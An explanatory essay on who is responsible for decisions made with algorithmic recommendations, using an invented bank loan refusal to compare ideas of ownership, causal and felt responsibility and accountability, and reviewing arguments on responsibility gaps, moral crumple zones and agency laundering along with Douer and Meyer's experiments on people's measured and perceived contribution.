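# Who Owns an Algorithm's Recommendation? Professional Responsibility, Complacency and Divided Work with AI

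## What it means to own a decision made with an algorithm

Banks, hospitals, employers and public agencies use statistical models to help their staff make decisions about people, such as whom to lend to, which scan needs a second look and which applicant to interview. These models find patterns in records of past cases and use them to turn the details of a new case into a score or a recommendation. The people who build a model and the people who act on it usually have different jobs. Data scientists (including machine-learning engineers) build, test and maintain the model. Domain experts, such as doctors, recruiters and loan consultants, are trained in the field where the organisation uses it. When a recommendation turns out badly, it is often unclear whose decision it was. Philosophers, psychologists, lawyers and organisation researchers have all studied this problem, often using the same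 few words to mean different things.

An invented loan application can show how the words differ. A self-employed courier asks his bank for €12,000 to replace his van. Eighteen months earlier, a data scientist trained the bank's model on old loans. She chose to have it predict whether a borrower would fall ninety days behind within two years. She also chose to fill gaps in self-employed people's income records with zeros.

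A manager in consumer credit then set the threshold, the predicted risk above which the bank refuses a loan. A loan of this size earns the bank about €900 if the customer repays and costs it about €9,000 if he defaults, so the bank breaks even at a risk of 900 / (900 + 9,000), or roughly 9%. The manager wanted fewer defaults that year and chose 6%.

The courier's score is 7.4%. The consultant across from him never sees that number. She sees only the word "refuse" on her screen, and the software doesn't let her change it. She has eight years of his account history in front of her and thinks he would repay. She tells him no, and he asks her why.

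### Four things that can come apart

A person owns a decision when they stand behind it as their own, can give reasons for it, and accept that they must answer for it. The consultant fails to meet at least the first two conditions. *Owning Decisions* (Zeiser, 2024) describes a similar but narrower idea, "decision ownership". For Zeiser, a decision belongs to a person when it reflects their value-judgements, which he distinguishes from whether they can justify it and whether they are the right person to blame. He also rules out ownership by luck. Even if the consultant would have refused the courier anyway, on grounds that happened to match the model's, in his view the refusal wouldn't be hers unless she had some insight into what the model counts in an applicant's favour.

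It is hard to find anyone else at the bank who owns this refusal. The manager can defend a 6% line in general, and the data scientist can perhaps defend her zeros, but neither has heard of the courier.

Both still have plenty of causal responsibility, which is the degree to which a person's own judgement determined the outcome. The consultant's judgement made no difference, but if the manager had set the line at the break-even point, the courier would have his van. If the data scientist had filled the gaps with the courier's average monthly income, his score might have dropped to 5%, which would also have got him the van.

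Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, put a number on this for yes-or-no decisions. Let Y be the system's output and X the human's action. Their measure of human responsibility is

$$Resp(X) = \frac{H(X \mid Y)}{H(X)}$$

H(X) is Shannon's entropy, the uncertainty (in bits) about what the person will do. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the system's output is known. Suppose a consultant, unlike the one above, may depart from the recommendation, and the system recommends refusal half the time. If she departs from it in one case in ten, equally often in each direction, H(X) is 1 bit and H(X|Y) is about 0.47, so her share is 0.47. Her share falls to 0.08 if she departs in one case in a hundred, and to 0 if she never does.

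The measure averages, over many cases, what the person adds beyond the machine, whether or not the addition is any good. A consultant who ignored the screen and tossed a coin would therefore score a perfect 1, while one who read every file carefully and agreed with the system every time would score 0. The measure also can't show who determined the outcome in the courier's case alone.

Felt responsibility is how responsible a person says they are for an outcome, and it needn't match their causal role. The consultant may feel wretched about a refusal she had no part in choosing, while the data scientist may feel nothing. Felt responsibility also differs from what onlookers think. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, ask readers of a story whether a decision seems to reflect the fictional reviewer's own judgement,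 and they label the answer "psychological ownership". Because the readers are rating somebody else, their answers don't show whether a real reviewer would stand behind the decision.

Accountability means that other people can require someone to explain a decision and bear consequences for it. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) gives a definition that is still widely used. It involves an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify their conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These consequences need only be possible. Openness alone is not enough, so a bank that published a full description of its model would not make anyone accountable for the courier's loan by doing so.

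The courier can start this process. A post on the Blog of the APA (2023), the American Philosophical Association's site, points out that a loan applicant can ask a human adviser for reasons and, if they don't satisfy him, go to her supervisor or a regulator. Suppose the courier goes to the supervisor, who finds the consultant's name on the file and asks her for a written explanation. The consultant now has to answer for a refusal that she did not decide and cannot explain.

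Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021), in *Computer Says No*, worry about employees whose practical influence over decisions shrinks while their responsibility for them stays the same. They conclude that an employer cannot hold staff accountable for a system's discrimination if it never enabled them to understand and scrutinise the system. This is best read as a claim about what employers may fairly do. On Bovens's definition, the consultant is accountable as soon as her supervisor can demand an explanation and act on it, whether or not that is fair. The reverse mismatch is also possible. Zeiser mentions the manager who takes the blame for an employee's decision. A consultant whose judgement settles every case in a branch that nobody reviews has causal responsibility but almost no accountability.

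The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a real refusal similar to the invented bank's in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had turned down the claimant, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. SCHUFA gave OQ her score and outlined its method in broad terms, but it cited trade secrecy and would not disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them. It added that its clients made the actual decisions about contracts. The German court that referred the case recognized that an applicant might not be able to get the missing explanation from the lender either, because the lender didn't have it.

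The word "responsibility" has several meanings. Besio, Fedtke and colleagues, following the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, argue in *Algorithmic responsibility without accountability* that an algorithm can take responsibility in the sense that it absorbs uncertainty in an organisation's decisions, although nobody can hold it accountable for errors. A reader who took "responsibility" to mean blame or a feeling would find the claim absurd.

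### Complacency, bias and diffusion

So far, the consultant has had little reason to check the system's recommendations, because she couldn't change the decision. If the bank now lets her override them, her checking can affect the decision, and it can go wrong in several ways.

Automation complacency occurs when a person assumes an automated system works and monitors it too little. The bank's software imports applicants' income figures. The consultant used to compare them with the applicants' tax returns, but she stopped after a year without a mismatch.

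Automation bias is following a wrong recommendation, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Here the consultant does open the courier's tax return. She sees that the model has treated his gaps as months without income and knows this is false, but she confirms the refusal anyway because she assumes the model used information she can't see.

Diffusion of responsibility occurs when several parties share a task and each feels less responsible for it. The bank adds a second reviewer for refusals, and each reviewer takes the task less seriously because the other is there.

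A worker can show any of these without the others. The consultant who stopped comparing figures is complacent even if every figure since has been correct and she has had no wrong recommendation to follow. The consultant with the tax return open monitored the system well but then acted wrongly on what she found. The second reviewer may distrust the model and still skim the file because a colleague has read it. A consultant who works alone has no colleague to rely on but can be as complacent as anyone.

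The literature does not always separate complacency from automation bias cleanly. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, observe that researchers had typically treated the two separately, and they propose a single model for both. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, distinguish them by the machine's error, attributing automation bias to incorrect advice and complacency to missing advice. A problem that both the system and the worker missed can therefore be called either, depending on whether one is describing the worker's checking or the resulting mistake. Diffusion of responsibility is also hard to delimit. Adensamer and colleagues suggest that people hand responsibility to an automated system much as they hand it to other members of a group. If so, the machine itself may be one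 of the parties sharing the task.

Data scientists have a similar problem, called deferred responsibility, when they rely on a later human user to catch the model's errors. The data scientist who filled the gaps with zeros may have known that this was crude and released the model anyway because a consultant looks at every refusal. The consultant's ability to catch the error depends partly on the model's interpretability, which is how well people can understand why it gives the outputs it does. If her screen shows only the word "refuse", she has very little information for spotting the error.

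An organisation can also forget to make anyone responsible for a decision, even if everyone involved is conscientious. Adensamer and colleagues use the term "responsibility vacuum" for cases where nobody can tell whether responsibility for a particular decision lies with the managers who introduce a system, the developers, the people who test it or the staff who use it.

### Three working arrangements

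How much of this can happen depends on what the bank lets the consultant do.

With an advisory system, the worker may accept or reject the recommendation. The consultant who sees "refuse" can read the file and still approve the loan. She can fail to check the recommendation properly in any of the ways just described, but she can also own the decision if she can find out enough about the case and the model to have reasons of her own. Even with a formal right to override, her freedom to do so in practice depends on the procedure, because a single click is much easier than a three-page form that needs a supervisor's signature.

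A second kind of system narrows the choices and leaves the worker to pick among what remains. The consultant's screen might show €6,000 over three years and €8,000 with a guarantor, but not the €12,000 the courier asked for. She makes a real choice and can explain why she preferred one offer to the other, but not why the €12,000 was missing. Zeiser's main example is a recruiter, Susan, whose software ranks the applications and recommends promising candidates. If she reads only the applications it recommends, the software has made most of the decision before she begins.

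Douer and Meyer's ratio, extended from yes-or-no decisions to a choice among many, gives a rough measure of Susan's share in a hiring decision. Suppose the software cuts 200 applicants to 3 and Susan picks one, with every applicant equally likely beforehand to make the shortlist and everyone on it equally likely to get the job. The uncertainty about who gets the job is log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits, before the shortlist is known and log₂ 3, or 1.6 bits, afterward, so Susan's share is about 0.21. An observer who saw her choose among the three, and knew nothing of the other 197, would calculate her share as 1.

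A substitutive system makes the decision itself and leaves the worker to carry it out or explain it. The courier's case, as first told, involves such a system, and real loan consultants have worked under one. When the system refuses a loan, the consultant can't fall into automation bias because she chooses nothing. She has no causal share in the refusal, but she may be no less accountable for it.

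On paper, SCHUFA's role was advisory: it gave lenders a probability score and left the lending decisions to them. But the judgment, as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, found that an insufficient score leads "in almost all cases" to a refusal. The court held that producing the score already counts as an automated decision under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, when the lender draws strongly on it. This legal classification leaves open whether anyone at the lender could have defended the refusal as their own decision.

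Researchers have studied these questions with several kinds of evidence, each of which measures something different. Philosophers can work out by argument alone what ownership requires, but not how often workers have it. Laboratory experiments come closest to measuring causal responsibility, because the experimenter knows which recommendations are wrong and can compare people's choices with and without them. However, the participants often have no customer in front of them and no career at stake. Questionnaires record felt responsibility or, when respondents read about a stranger's decision, the responsibility that onlookers assign. Field studies follow people who use the system in their jobs, usually in one or two organisations where many other things changed in the same period. Interviews show how data scientists and domain experts describe the division of work between them, which may differ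 from how they divide it in practice. Work logs show how often and how quickly people accept recommendations, but a four-second acceptance may mean inattention or an easy case. Court records document accountability at its most formal, but only for the small share of disputes that someone chose to take to court.

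## Philosophical arguments about why ownership weakens

The consultant who turned down the courier couldn't own the refusal because the software left her nothing to decide. Philosophers have also argued that people can lose ownership of decisions even when they have the final say. Zeiser's argument is the most direct because it concerns whose judgement a decision expresses. Four other arguments, on responsibility gaps, "many hands", "moral crumple zones" and "agency laundering", mainly concern who deserves blame, and they differ on whether anybody does.

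### Whose values a decision expresses

Zeiser treats the question of whose decision it was as one of attributability, a term he takes from the philosopher Gary Watson. On Watson's view, what people do discloses what they value, so a lenient judge makes lenient decisions. Zeiser thinks that writers on AI have concentrated on blame and mostly overlooked attributability. His argument runs roughly as follows:

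1. A decision is a person's own to the extent that it reflects value judgements they hold and have knowingly endorsed.
2. Decision-support tools contain value judgements that can change the outcome.
3. The people who use these tools often can't tell what those judgements are, and so can't endorse them.
4. Therefore, decisions made with these tools are often less the user's own, even when the user has the last word.

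The argument is easiest to accept for tools that recommend an action. Zeiser describes a neural network trained on physicians' past treatment decisions for breast cancer patients. For a new patient, it estimates how likely a physician would be to choose each therapy, and a doctor can read the estimates as recommendations. The estimates show what her colleagues tended to choose, but not how those colleagues weighed survival against side effects. If she follows the top recommendation, she may be unable to say what trade-off she has made.

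One remedy would be to have the tool supply only facts and leave value judgments to the user. For example, a model might classify a mole as potentially cancerous, and the doctor would still decide whether to remove it, watch it or leave it alone. Zeiser agrees that this helps but denies that it makes the tool neutral, because someone had to choose what the model would predict, how to sample and clean the data, and which standard of fairness, if any, to apply.

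Suppose the bank changes the consultant's screen so that it reads "7.4% risk of default" and lets her decide. She will lend at any risk below the break-even point of 9%, so the courier gets his van. But the score still depends on the data scientist's ninety-day definition of default, which counts a borrower who misses a winter's payments and then repays everything the same as one who never repays. The consultant might not consider the first loan bad. If nobody has told her about the definition, she is using the data scientist's idea of a bad loan without knowing it.

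Only some flaws in a model raise this problem. Zeiser draws on Schmidt, Baum and colleagues (2022), who separate disagreements about the facts from disagreements about what the facts count for. The zeros in the courier's income record are a factual mistake, and the consultant and the data scientist might fully agree once it was corrected. But they could also agree on every fact and still disagree about the ninety-day definition. Zeiser considers this second kind of disagreement an especially pressing threat to attributability.

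Zeiser's standard for ownership is demanding. Long before banks had models, loan staff applied rules they hadn't chosen. A consultant whose paper manual told her to refuse anyone self-employed for less than two years may have thought the rule was silly. By Zeiser's standard, her refusals weren't fully hers either. He can accept this, because he thinks attributability probably comes in degrees. But it means a model takes away less ownership when it replaces a rulebook than when it replaces free judgement, although the consultant could at least read the rulebook.

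Zeiser also leaves open how much the loss matters, saying it depends on how important individual agency is for the task. Few people would mind if a clerk issued parking fines without expressing any of her own values, but they might mind more if a doctor advised on end-of-life care that way.

### Control, knowledge and the responsibility gap

Arguments about blame usually start from two conditions. According to *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, an article on medical AI, a person must have had some power to influence the outcome (the control condition), and must have known the relevant facts or been in a position where others could reasonably expect them to know (the knowledge, or epistemic, condition). *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* gives the example of a driver whose wheel comes off. She is not to blame for the damage if she drove responsibly, had the car checked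 regularly and couldn't have foreseen the fault. If she had skipped the checks for years, her ignorance would be a much worse excuse.

Andreas Matthias thought that learning machines would leave both conditions unmet. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) begins with how responsibility normally passes from a manufacturer to an operator. An operating manual specifies what a machine will do, and the operator accepts responsibility by using the machine as the manual describes. Even a candle has an implicit manual. If a man burns down his house while using a candle properly, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles aren't supposed to explode.

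Matthias argues that this arrangement fails for some machines:

1. It is unjust to hold people responsible for what a machine does if they lacked sufficient control over it.
2. Some machines keep learning while in use, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict or control what they will do in a particular case.
3. The machine can't bear responsibility itself.
4. Therefore, nobody can justly bear responsibility for some of the harm these machines cause.

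One of his examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the system will eventually minimise overall waiting time, but could not have predicted what it would do that morning.

Matthias mostly assumes that the machine isn't responsible, but *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* reports that the philosopher Christian List thinks AI systems might be appropriate bearers of responsibility, as organisations are. That would formally fill the gap, but the courier would still have no one at the bank who could answer for the decision to refuse him.

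Unlike the lift, the bank's model stopped learning when the data scientist finished training it, so it doesn't drift into new behaviour while the consultant uses it. Matthias also thinks makers lose control because nobody can read what a neural network has learned and people can only test it. But testing can reveal a lot. If the data scientist had run a few hundred self-employed applicants through the model and compared its scores with what happened to their loans, she would probably have noticed the trouble with the zeros. It is reasonable to expect her to have known about people like this courier, even though she couldn't have known about him in particular.

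Matthias anticipates this reply in a footnote, where he says that a statistic, such as the share of lifts that run close to their best performance, doesn't guarantee against errors and so doesn't help settle who is responsible. This seems too strong. People are often held responsible for risks when they knew only the odds. For example, a driver who runs a red light is responsible for the risk even if he didn't know whether anyone was crossing.

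Matthias also discusses a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images. Its programmers accepted more false alarms to make missed cancers very unlikely. He thinks nobody can justly blame the programmer for a false alarm if everyone knew the machine's limits. Even if he is right, somebody decided how many false alarms to accept for each missed cancer avoided, and that person can own the trade-off.

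Matthias rejects the idea of having a pathologist check each diagnosis, because the machine was meant for places with no pathologist. If every machine came with an expert, he says, nobody would need the machine. Hospitals and banks have since found many reasons to use both, so his argument doesn't apply directly to a professional with an advisory system. It does apply if her checking is useless. Matthias says that people can't supervise a machine that has more information than they do or works too fast for them to follow. Whether a particular doctor or loan consultant is in that position depends on the tool and the job.

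A responsibility gap might also be tolerable. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems don't necessarily create such a gap, and that it wouldn't necessarily be a problem if they did. Matthias himself notes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society often shares the cost through taxes and insurance. The bank could compensate the courier without finding anyone at fault.

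In 2004, Matthias worried that people might be blamed for things they had too little power over. In a 2023 interview with The Irish Times, he raised a different concern, that powerful people escape accountability. He said that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and people rich enough to ignore the rules.

### Many hands

Helen Nissenbaum's argument works even if the machine is perfectly predictable. Her 1996 article "Accountability in a Computerized Society" described four barriers to accountability, which Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) later revisited for machine learning. One is the problem of "many hands", the difficulty of assigning moral responsibility for an outcome that many people helped to cause. Developers can also dismiss errors as unavoidable bugs, people can blame the computer as if it were a moral agent, and companies can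 own software without being liable for it. ("Ownership" in that last case means property.)

According to the many-hands argument, people normally blame someone who caused a harm, had control over what they did and knew enough about it. In a large computer system, one person may set the policy, another write the code and a third act on the output, so often nobody meets all three conditions for the whole outcome. The person whose act led most visibly to the harm may have decided very little.

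This describes the bank well, but it doesn't show that nobody there is responsible for anything. People can share responsibility without each having less of it. The data scientist can be fully responsible for the zeros and the manager fully responsible for the 6%, even though neither considered the courier's case.

A harder problem is getting the right person to answer for a decision. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, describe a human resources employee who rates applicants with software. She has too little training to know that the software is unsuited to some of the jobs, her managers push her to use it, and she has no time to evaluate everyone herself. If a rejected applicant asks for an explanation, she can truthfully say that she thought the rating was the fairest method available, though she is mistaken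 about the software. The applicant may be entitled to an explanation from the employee's department but not from the managers whose choices about training and deadlines led her to rely on the software.

*Find the Gap* similarly argues that the people inside autonomous systems in general rarely have roles that require them to answer to those the systems may harm. Organisations can change some of this. The bank could put the manager's name on the 6% threshold and send the manager any complaints about it. That wouldn't make refusing the courier one person's considered decision, but the consultant would no longer have to defend a number she didn't choose.

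### Blaming the nearest human

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. The difference is that this protects the technology rather than the people using it. Elish observes that designers, managers, regulators and machines share control of such systems, but formal rules and public attention still focus on the person at the controls. That person therefore tends to take more of the blame than their control over events would justify.

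One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, and the automation handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down. Eventually the nose was so high that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Each time a pilot began to lower the nose to correct the mistake, the reading became valid again and the stall warning came back. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

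American headlines focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane. Elish also points to US aviation regulations, which make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft. Under the certification standards, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have malfunctioned.

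The pilots made a terrible mistake, and Elish accepts that they should have had the knowledge and time to recover. She objects to how much of the blame fell on them. She draws on a small number of famous accidents, which can show that operators sometimes take too much blame, but not how often.

Elish also describes a case in which the operators were not blamed. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that by the time the accidents became public, months of inquiry had already found the manufacturer at fault. The technicians also had no sign that the machine had malfunctioned except patients' reports of pain. If she is right about why these technicians escaped blame, a consultant with an override button is more likely to become a crumple zone than one without, because people can say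 the consultant should have pressed it.

Elish and Matthias both think it unfair to blame people for what they couldn't control. But Matthias expects that in some cases there will be nobody left to blame. In Elish's cases, other people also had a part in the failure, and the focus on the operator makes them harder to see.

### Using a system to disown a choice

People can also use a system to get rid of responsibility that is plainly theirs. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, call this agency laundering. They imagine a university department chair who wants to abolish phlogiston studies without facing the angry phlogistologists. The chair has the authority to do it alone, but appoints a committee of people who are certain to vote for abolition. When the phlogistologists complain, the chair says the committee decided.

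On their definition, someone launders their agency when five things are true:

1. They are morally responsible for some matter.
2. They make sure that another person, process or tool plays a causal part in it.
3. They present that other party as, for example, neutral or reliable.
4. They thereby obscure how much they caused themselves.
5. As a result, they don't properly account for things that they are responsible for.

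Suppose the bank's manager doesn't like lending to self-employed people. The manager knows that the zeros will push most of them over the threshold, installs the model, and tells the staff that it is objective. The manager has full control and knowledge but hasn't given an honest account of the decision, and the consultant and the courier don't know that they should ask the manager for one.

Suppose a different manager tests the same model, believes in good faith that it is the best available, and explains the choice to anyone who asks. The software and the refusals are the same, but this manager hasn't laundered anything. Rubel and colleagues draw the same contrast with a second chair, who appoints a committee out of a real commitment to democratic government, even though the result is predictable. An investigator would therefore have to find out what the manager knew and said, as well as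 what the model did.

It is less clear whether someone can launder their agency without having wanted the result. In 2017, the news organisation ProPublica found that Facebook's automated advertising system let it target people in a category called "Jew hater". The system also suggested more categories to enlarge the audience. Facebook explained that algorithms had created the categories from what users typed into their profiles. Rubel and colleagues call this a clear case of agency laundering. But nothing in their account suggests that Facebook set out to sell antisemitic advertising, whereas the chair in their example set out to abolish phlogiston studies. The five conditions don't include intention, so they can cover both cases, but Facebook's fault looks more like carelessness followed by a bad excuse.

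### Laboratory tests, colleagues and captains

Doctors relied on laboratory tests and second opinions long before they had AI, and few people concluded that the resulting decisions weren't theirs. If doctors can own a decision based on a blood test they couldn't perform, they may also be able to own one based on a model they couldn't build. Zeiser accepts that people can't avoid relying on studies and testimony that contain other people's value judgements, but argues that machine learning may be worse because developers make value judgements at many stages, often by intuition and without a formal method that others could examine.

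That is a difference of degree, and it won't hold for every test or every model. A more useful difference is what the professional can find out. A doctor who orders a PSA test, a blood test used to screen for prostate cancer, sees the patient's value (say 4.5) next to the laboratory's cut-off (say 4), and can decide that a result slightly over the cut-off means little for a particular patient. If a colleague gives her an odd opinion, she can ask him why. The consultant who sees only "refuse" can do neither, but if the bank showed her the 7.4%, the 6% and the definition of default, she would be in much the same position as the doctor. Loi and Spielkamp also say that these accountability problems aren't necessarily distinctive to AI. The objection is therefore a good argument against the claim that algorithms are a special threat to ownership. It doesn't show that the consultant owns her decision,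 and a doctor who acted on a test result without knowing what the test measured wouldn't fully own hers either.

Another objection is that adopting advice is a choice. Loi and Spielkamp hold that delegating a task to a machine is still the person's own action, even when the conditions for delegation are poor. If the consultant can override the model but confirms a refusal in two seconds, she chose to rely on it, and her supervisor can fairly ask why she didn't open the file. Zeiser likewise thinks that someone who can't explain a decision because they relied on an opaque system may still deserve blame for negligence.

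But the consultant can own her decision to rely on the model without owning the judgements built into it, such as the ninety-day definition or the 6% threshold. How much she owns even that decision depends on her alternatives. The human resources employee had a choice in theory, but her deadlines and managers made one option much easier than the other.

People also take responsibility through their roles, sometimes for things they don't fully control. Rubel and colleagues borrow the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's story of a captain who gets drunk and wrecks his ship. A court convicts the captain of negligence, and his employer has to pay for the losses despite having no part in steering the ship. The captain's role required him to anticipate danger and prepare for it. A bank might say that a consultant's role likewise makes her responsible for every loan she signs.

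A role can make someone accountable, but Rubel and colleagues think a person is morally responsible for something that has already happened only if they also helped to cause it and had the necessary capacities and access to relevant information. Captains usually have powers to match their duties, since they can change course or refuse to sail, but the consultant had a duty and no power to change the screen.

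Zeiser mentions a more extreme version of this idea, "blank check responsibility", in which a person agrees in advance to take responsibility for whatever a system does. A director of the bank could accept responsibility for all of the model's refusals. The courier would then have somebody to complain to, which is worth having, but the director would know no more about the courier's loan than before.

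### Which disagreements are empirical

Some of these disputes depend on facts that researchers could collect. They could measure how much the manager's values matter at the bank by counting the past applications that scored between 6% and 9%, which the manager's threshold turned from approvals into refusals. They could then show the consultants the threshold and the definition of default, and ask whether they would have made the same choices. If nearly all of them would have, the bank could fix most of Zeiser's problem by telling its staff about the model's assumptions.

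Matthias's responsibility gap depends partly on whether experts can catch a model's errors, which researchers can test on cases with known answers. The many-hands problem gets worse if developers work less carefully because they expect users to catch mistakes, and researchers can interview developers about this. A charge of agency laundering depends on what somebody knew at the time, so emails and test reports may be better evidence than any experiment.

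Elish's claim is partly empirical and partly moral. Researchers can vary how much control an operator had and ask people whom they blame for a bad outcome. But Liu and Li point out that these judgements may also reflect a person's authority, duties and opportunities to prevent the error. If people blame the consultant more than her causal role would justify, they may be misjudging her control, or they may think her position gave her a duty to speak up, and whether she had that duty is a moral question.

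Philosophers also disagree about whether a person must endorse the values in a tool before a decision counts as theirs. Some who seem to disagree are talking about different things. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* notes that some writers on the responsibility gap ask who deserves punishment, while others ask who must explain and justify what happened. One can consistently think that nobody deserves punishment for refusing the courier and that the bank still owes him an explanation.

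## Experiments on contribution and felt responsibility

A consultant who can override an algorithm may contribute a great deal to a decision or almost nothing, and her own impression of how much isn't necessarily accurate. Laboratory researchers can measure contribution and felt responsibility separately. They can set the machine's accuracy, calculate from a person's choices how much the person added, and then ask how responsible the person feels. The two measures often rise and fall together. But people can also feel responsible for an outcome they couldn't have changed, and they can contribute a lot to a decision by making it worse.

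### Calculating a person's share

Douer and Meyer's ratio, H(X|Y)/H(X), comes from their ResQu model. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) presents the general version, which measures how much the person contributes to the action that the person and the machine ultimately carry out. The model reduces to this ratio when a system gives yes-or-no advice and the person has the final say.

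The steps behind the share of 0.47, for a consultant who departs from one recommendation in ten, show what the ratio rewards. The top of the fraction is easiest to find from the identity

$$H(X \mid Y) = H(X,Y) - H(Y)$$

H(X,Y) is the uncertainty about the recommendation and the consultant's choice taken together. In 45% of cases both are "refuse", in 45% both are "approve", and each kind of disagreement makes up 5%. Shannon's formula then gives

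$$H(X,Y) = -2(0.45\log_2 0.45) - 2(0.05\log_2 0.05) \approx 1.47$$

H(Y) is 1 bit because the system recommends refusal half the time, so 0.47 bits remain. H(X) is also 1 bit because the consultant ends up refusing half the applicants, so her share is 0.47. The same steps give a share of 0.08 for one departure in a hundred.

She departed from the recommendation in only 10% of the cases, so her share of 0.47 doesn't mean that she decided 47% of them. The share rises quickly with the first few disagreements, and a consultant who followed the system 80% of the time would have a share of 0.72.

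The ratio also depends on the mix of cases. If the system recommended refusal for only one applicant in ten, and the consultant still departed from a tenth of each kind of recommendation, her share would be 0.69. Half of her refusals would then go against the system's recommendation. A bank that compared two branches by this number could easily mistake a difference in customers for a difference in consultants.

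The measure gives a score of 0 to a consultant who checks every file and always agrees with the system, and this problem gets worse as systems improve. Suppose the system is right 99 times in 100. A perfect checker would overrule it once in a hundred cases, preventing a bad decision, and score about 0.08. A consultant who never opened a file but clicked the wrong button once in a hundred cases would get the same score for causing a bad decision.

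Douer and Meyer's model also assumes that the person's habits stay the same. A consultant who reads every file in January and none by June would get a score that was wrong for both months. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the measure at several points, which would at least show the decline.

### Weak judges with a good machine

Douer and Meyer tested the model on 60 students at Tel Aviv University, in a task presented as quality control in a factory. On each trial, a student saw a rectangle that stood for a product. Defective products tended to be longer than intact ones, but the lengths overlapped, so nobody could sort them perfectly. A red or green square showed the system's classification, and the student then accepted or rejected the product. Students gained one point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact product, and lost two for accepting a defective one. Each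 student did 100 trials with each of two systems, and knew that only the second 50 counted towards their performance.

Douer and Meyer controlled how well each student could judge by changing how much the lengths overlapped. They measured this ability by d′, the distance in standard deviations between the average defective and the average intact product. It was 1 for half of the students (weak judges) and 2.3 for the other half (strong judges). The poor system also had a d′ of 1 and the good system 2.3, so they classified 69% and 87% of products correctly.

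The model's prediction of a person's share assumes that they know their own accuracy and the system's, and that they combine the two sources perfectly. The students' measured shares were based on what they actually did.

| Student | System | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak judge | Poor | 69% | 77% |
| Weak judge | Good | 12% | 46% |
| Strong judge | Poor | 87% | 85% |
| Strong judge | Good | 47% | 60% |

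The model did fairly well except when weak judges used the good system. They should have relied on the system almost entirely, but their own judgement accounted for almost half of the uncertainty in their choices. They would have done better to ignore the rectangles, since their combined d′ was 2.0, against 2.3 for the system alone. If they made both kinds of error equally often, they classified about 84% of products correctly, whereas copying the coloured square would have given them 87%.

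Students in both groups recognized that the good system was better, rating its ability at 5.4 on a seven-point scale, against 3.9 for the poor one. Douer and Meyer conclude that the weak judges overestimated their own ability relative to the system's, as people had in earlier studies of this kind.

A higher causal share is therefore not a goal in itself. A hospital that rewarded its doctors for high ResQu scores might get more disagreement with the software and more wrong diagnoses. The experiment also shows that people don't always rely on machines too much. These students relied too little on a good one, even though they learned after every trial whether they had been right.

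### A machine set for someone else's priorities

In the first experiment, both systems used the threshold that suited the students' points. The bank's consultant works with a threshold that a manager chose for other reasons. Douer and Meyer studied a similar mismatch in their second experiment.

All 30 students in the experiment were poor at telling defective products from intact ones, while both systems were good at it. One system used the students' own threshold for calling a product defective, and the other was set to let almost no defects through. The second system flagged 99.6% of defective products but also 65% of intact ones, so its red squares, which marked products as defective, were right only about half the time. Its green squares, which marked products as intact, were right 99% of the time.

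The model predicted that a student's share would rise from 12% with the matching threshold to 73% with the cautious one, but the measured shares were 43% and 85%. The cautious system was just as good at distinguishing the products, but it had so many false alarms that students had to do much of the sorting themselves. They handled the red squares nearly as well as the model prescribes, but with the green squares they kept second-guessing a classification that was almost certainly right.

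The bank's 6% threshold is a milder case of the same thing. If the bank let the consultant override the system, she should treat a refusal just above 6% as a weak signal and rely more on what she knows about the applicant. Under the model, her causal share would then go up. But somebody would have to tell her about the threshold. The students could learn from experience how little a red square meant because they saw the right answer each time, whereas a consultant never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan.

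### How much people think they contributed

Douer and Meyer also asked the students about what they call "subjective responsibility". Two of the three questions were about how far the student had relied on the system, and the third was about whether the student could have performed as well without it. These questions measure perceived contribution, and a student could report contributing very little but still feel awful about a defective product that got through.

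Perceived contribution followed measured contribution closely. In the first experiment, the weak judges rated their contribution at 4.3 out of 7 with the poor system and 2.5 with the good one. Across both experiments, the correlation between the average measured shares and the average ratings was 0.94. This correlation is based on only six averages, two of which come from the same condition run twice, so it is less impressive than it sounds. It also shows only that ratings rose and fell with measured shares, not that students judged the size of their contribution correctly.

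Students seem to have based these ratings more on their impression of the machine than on what they had done. In both of Douer and Meyer's experiments, the strongest link between the experimental conditions and the ratings was how capable students thought the system was. If that holds in offices, a bank that praised a new model to its staff might make them feel less involved, even if their decisions stayed the same. Douer and Meyer suggest giving workers continuous feedback on their own performance, the system's performance, and how much they are contributing.

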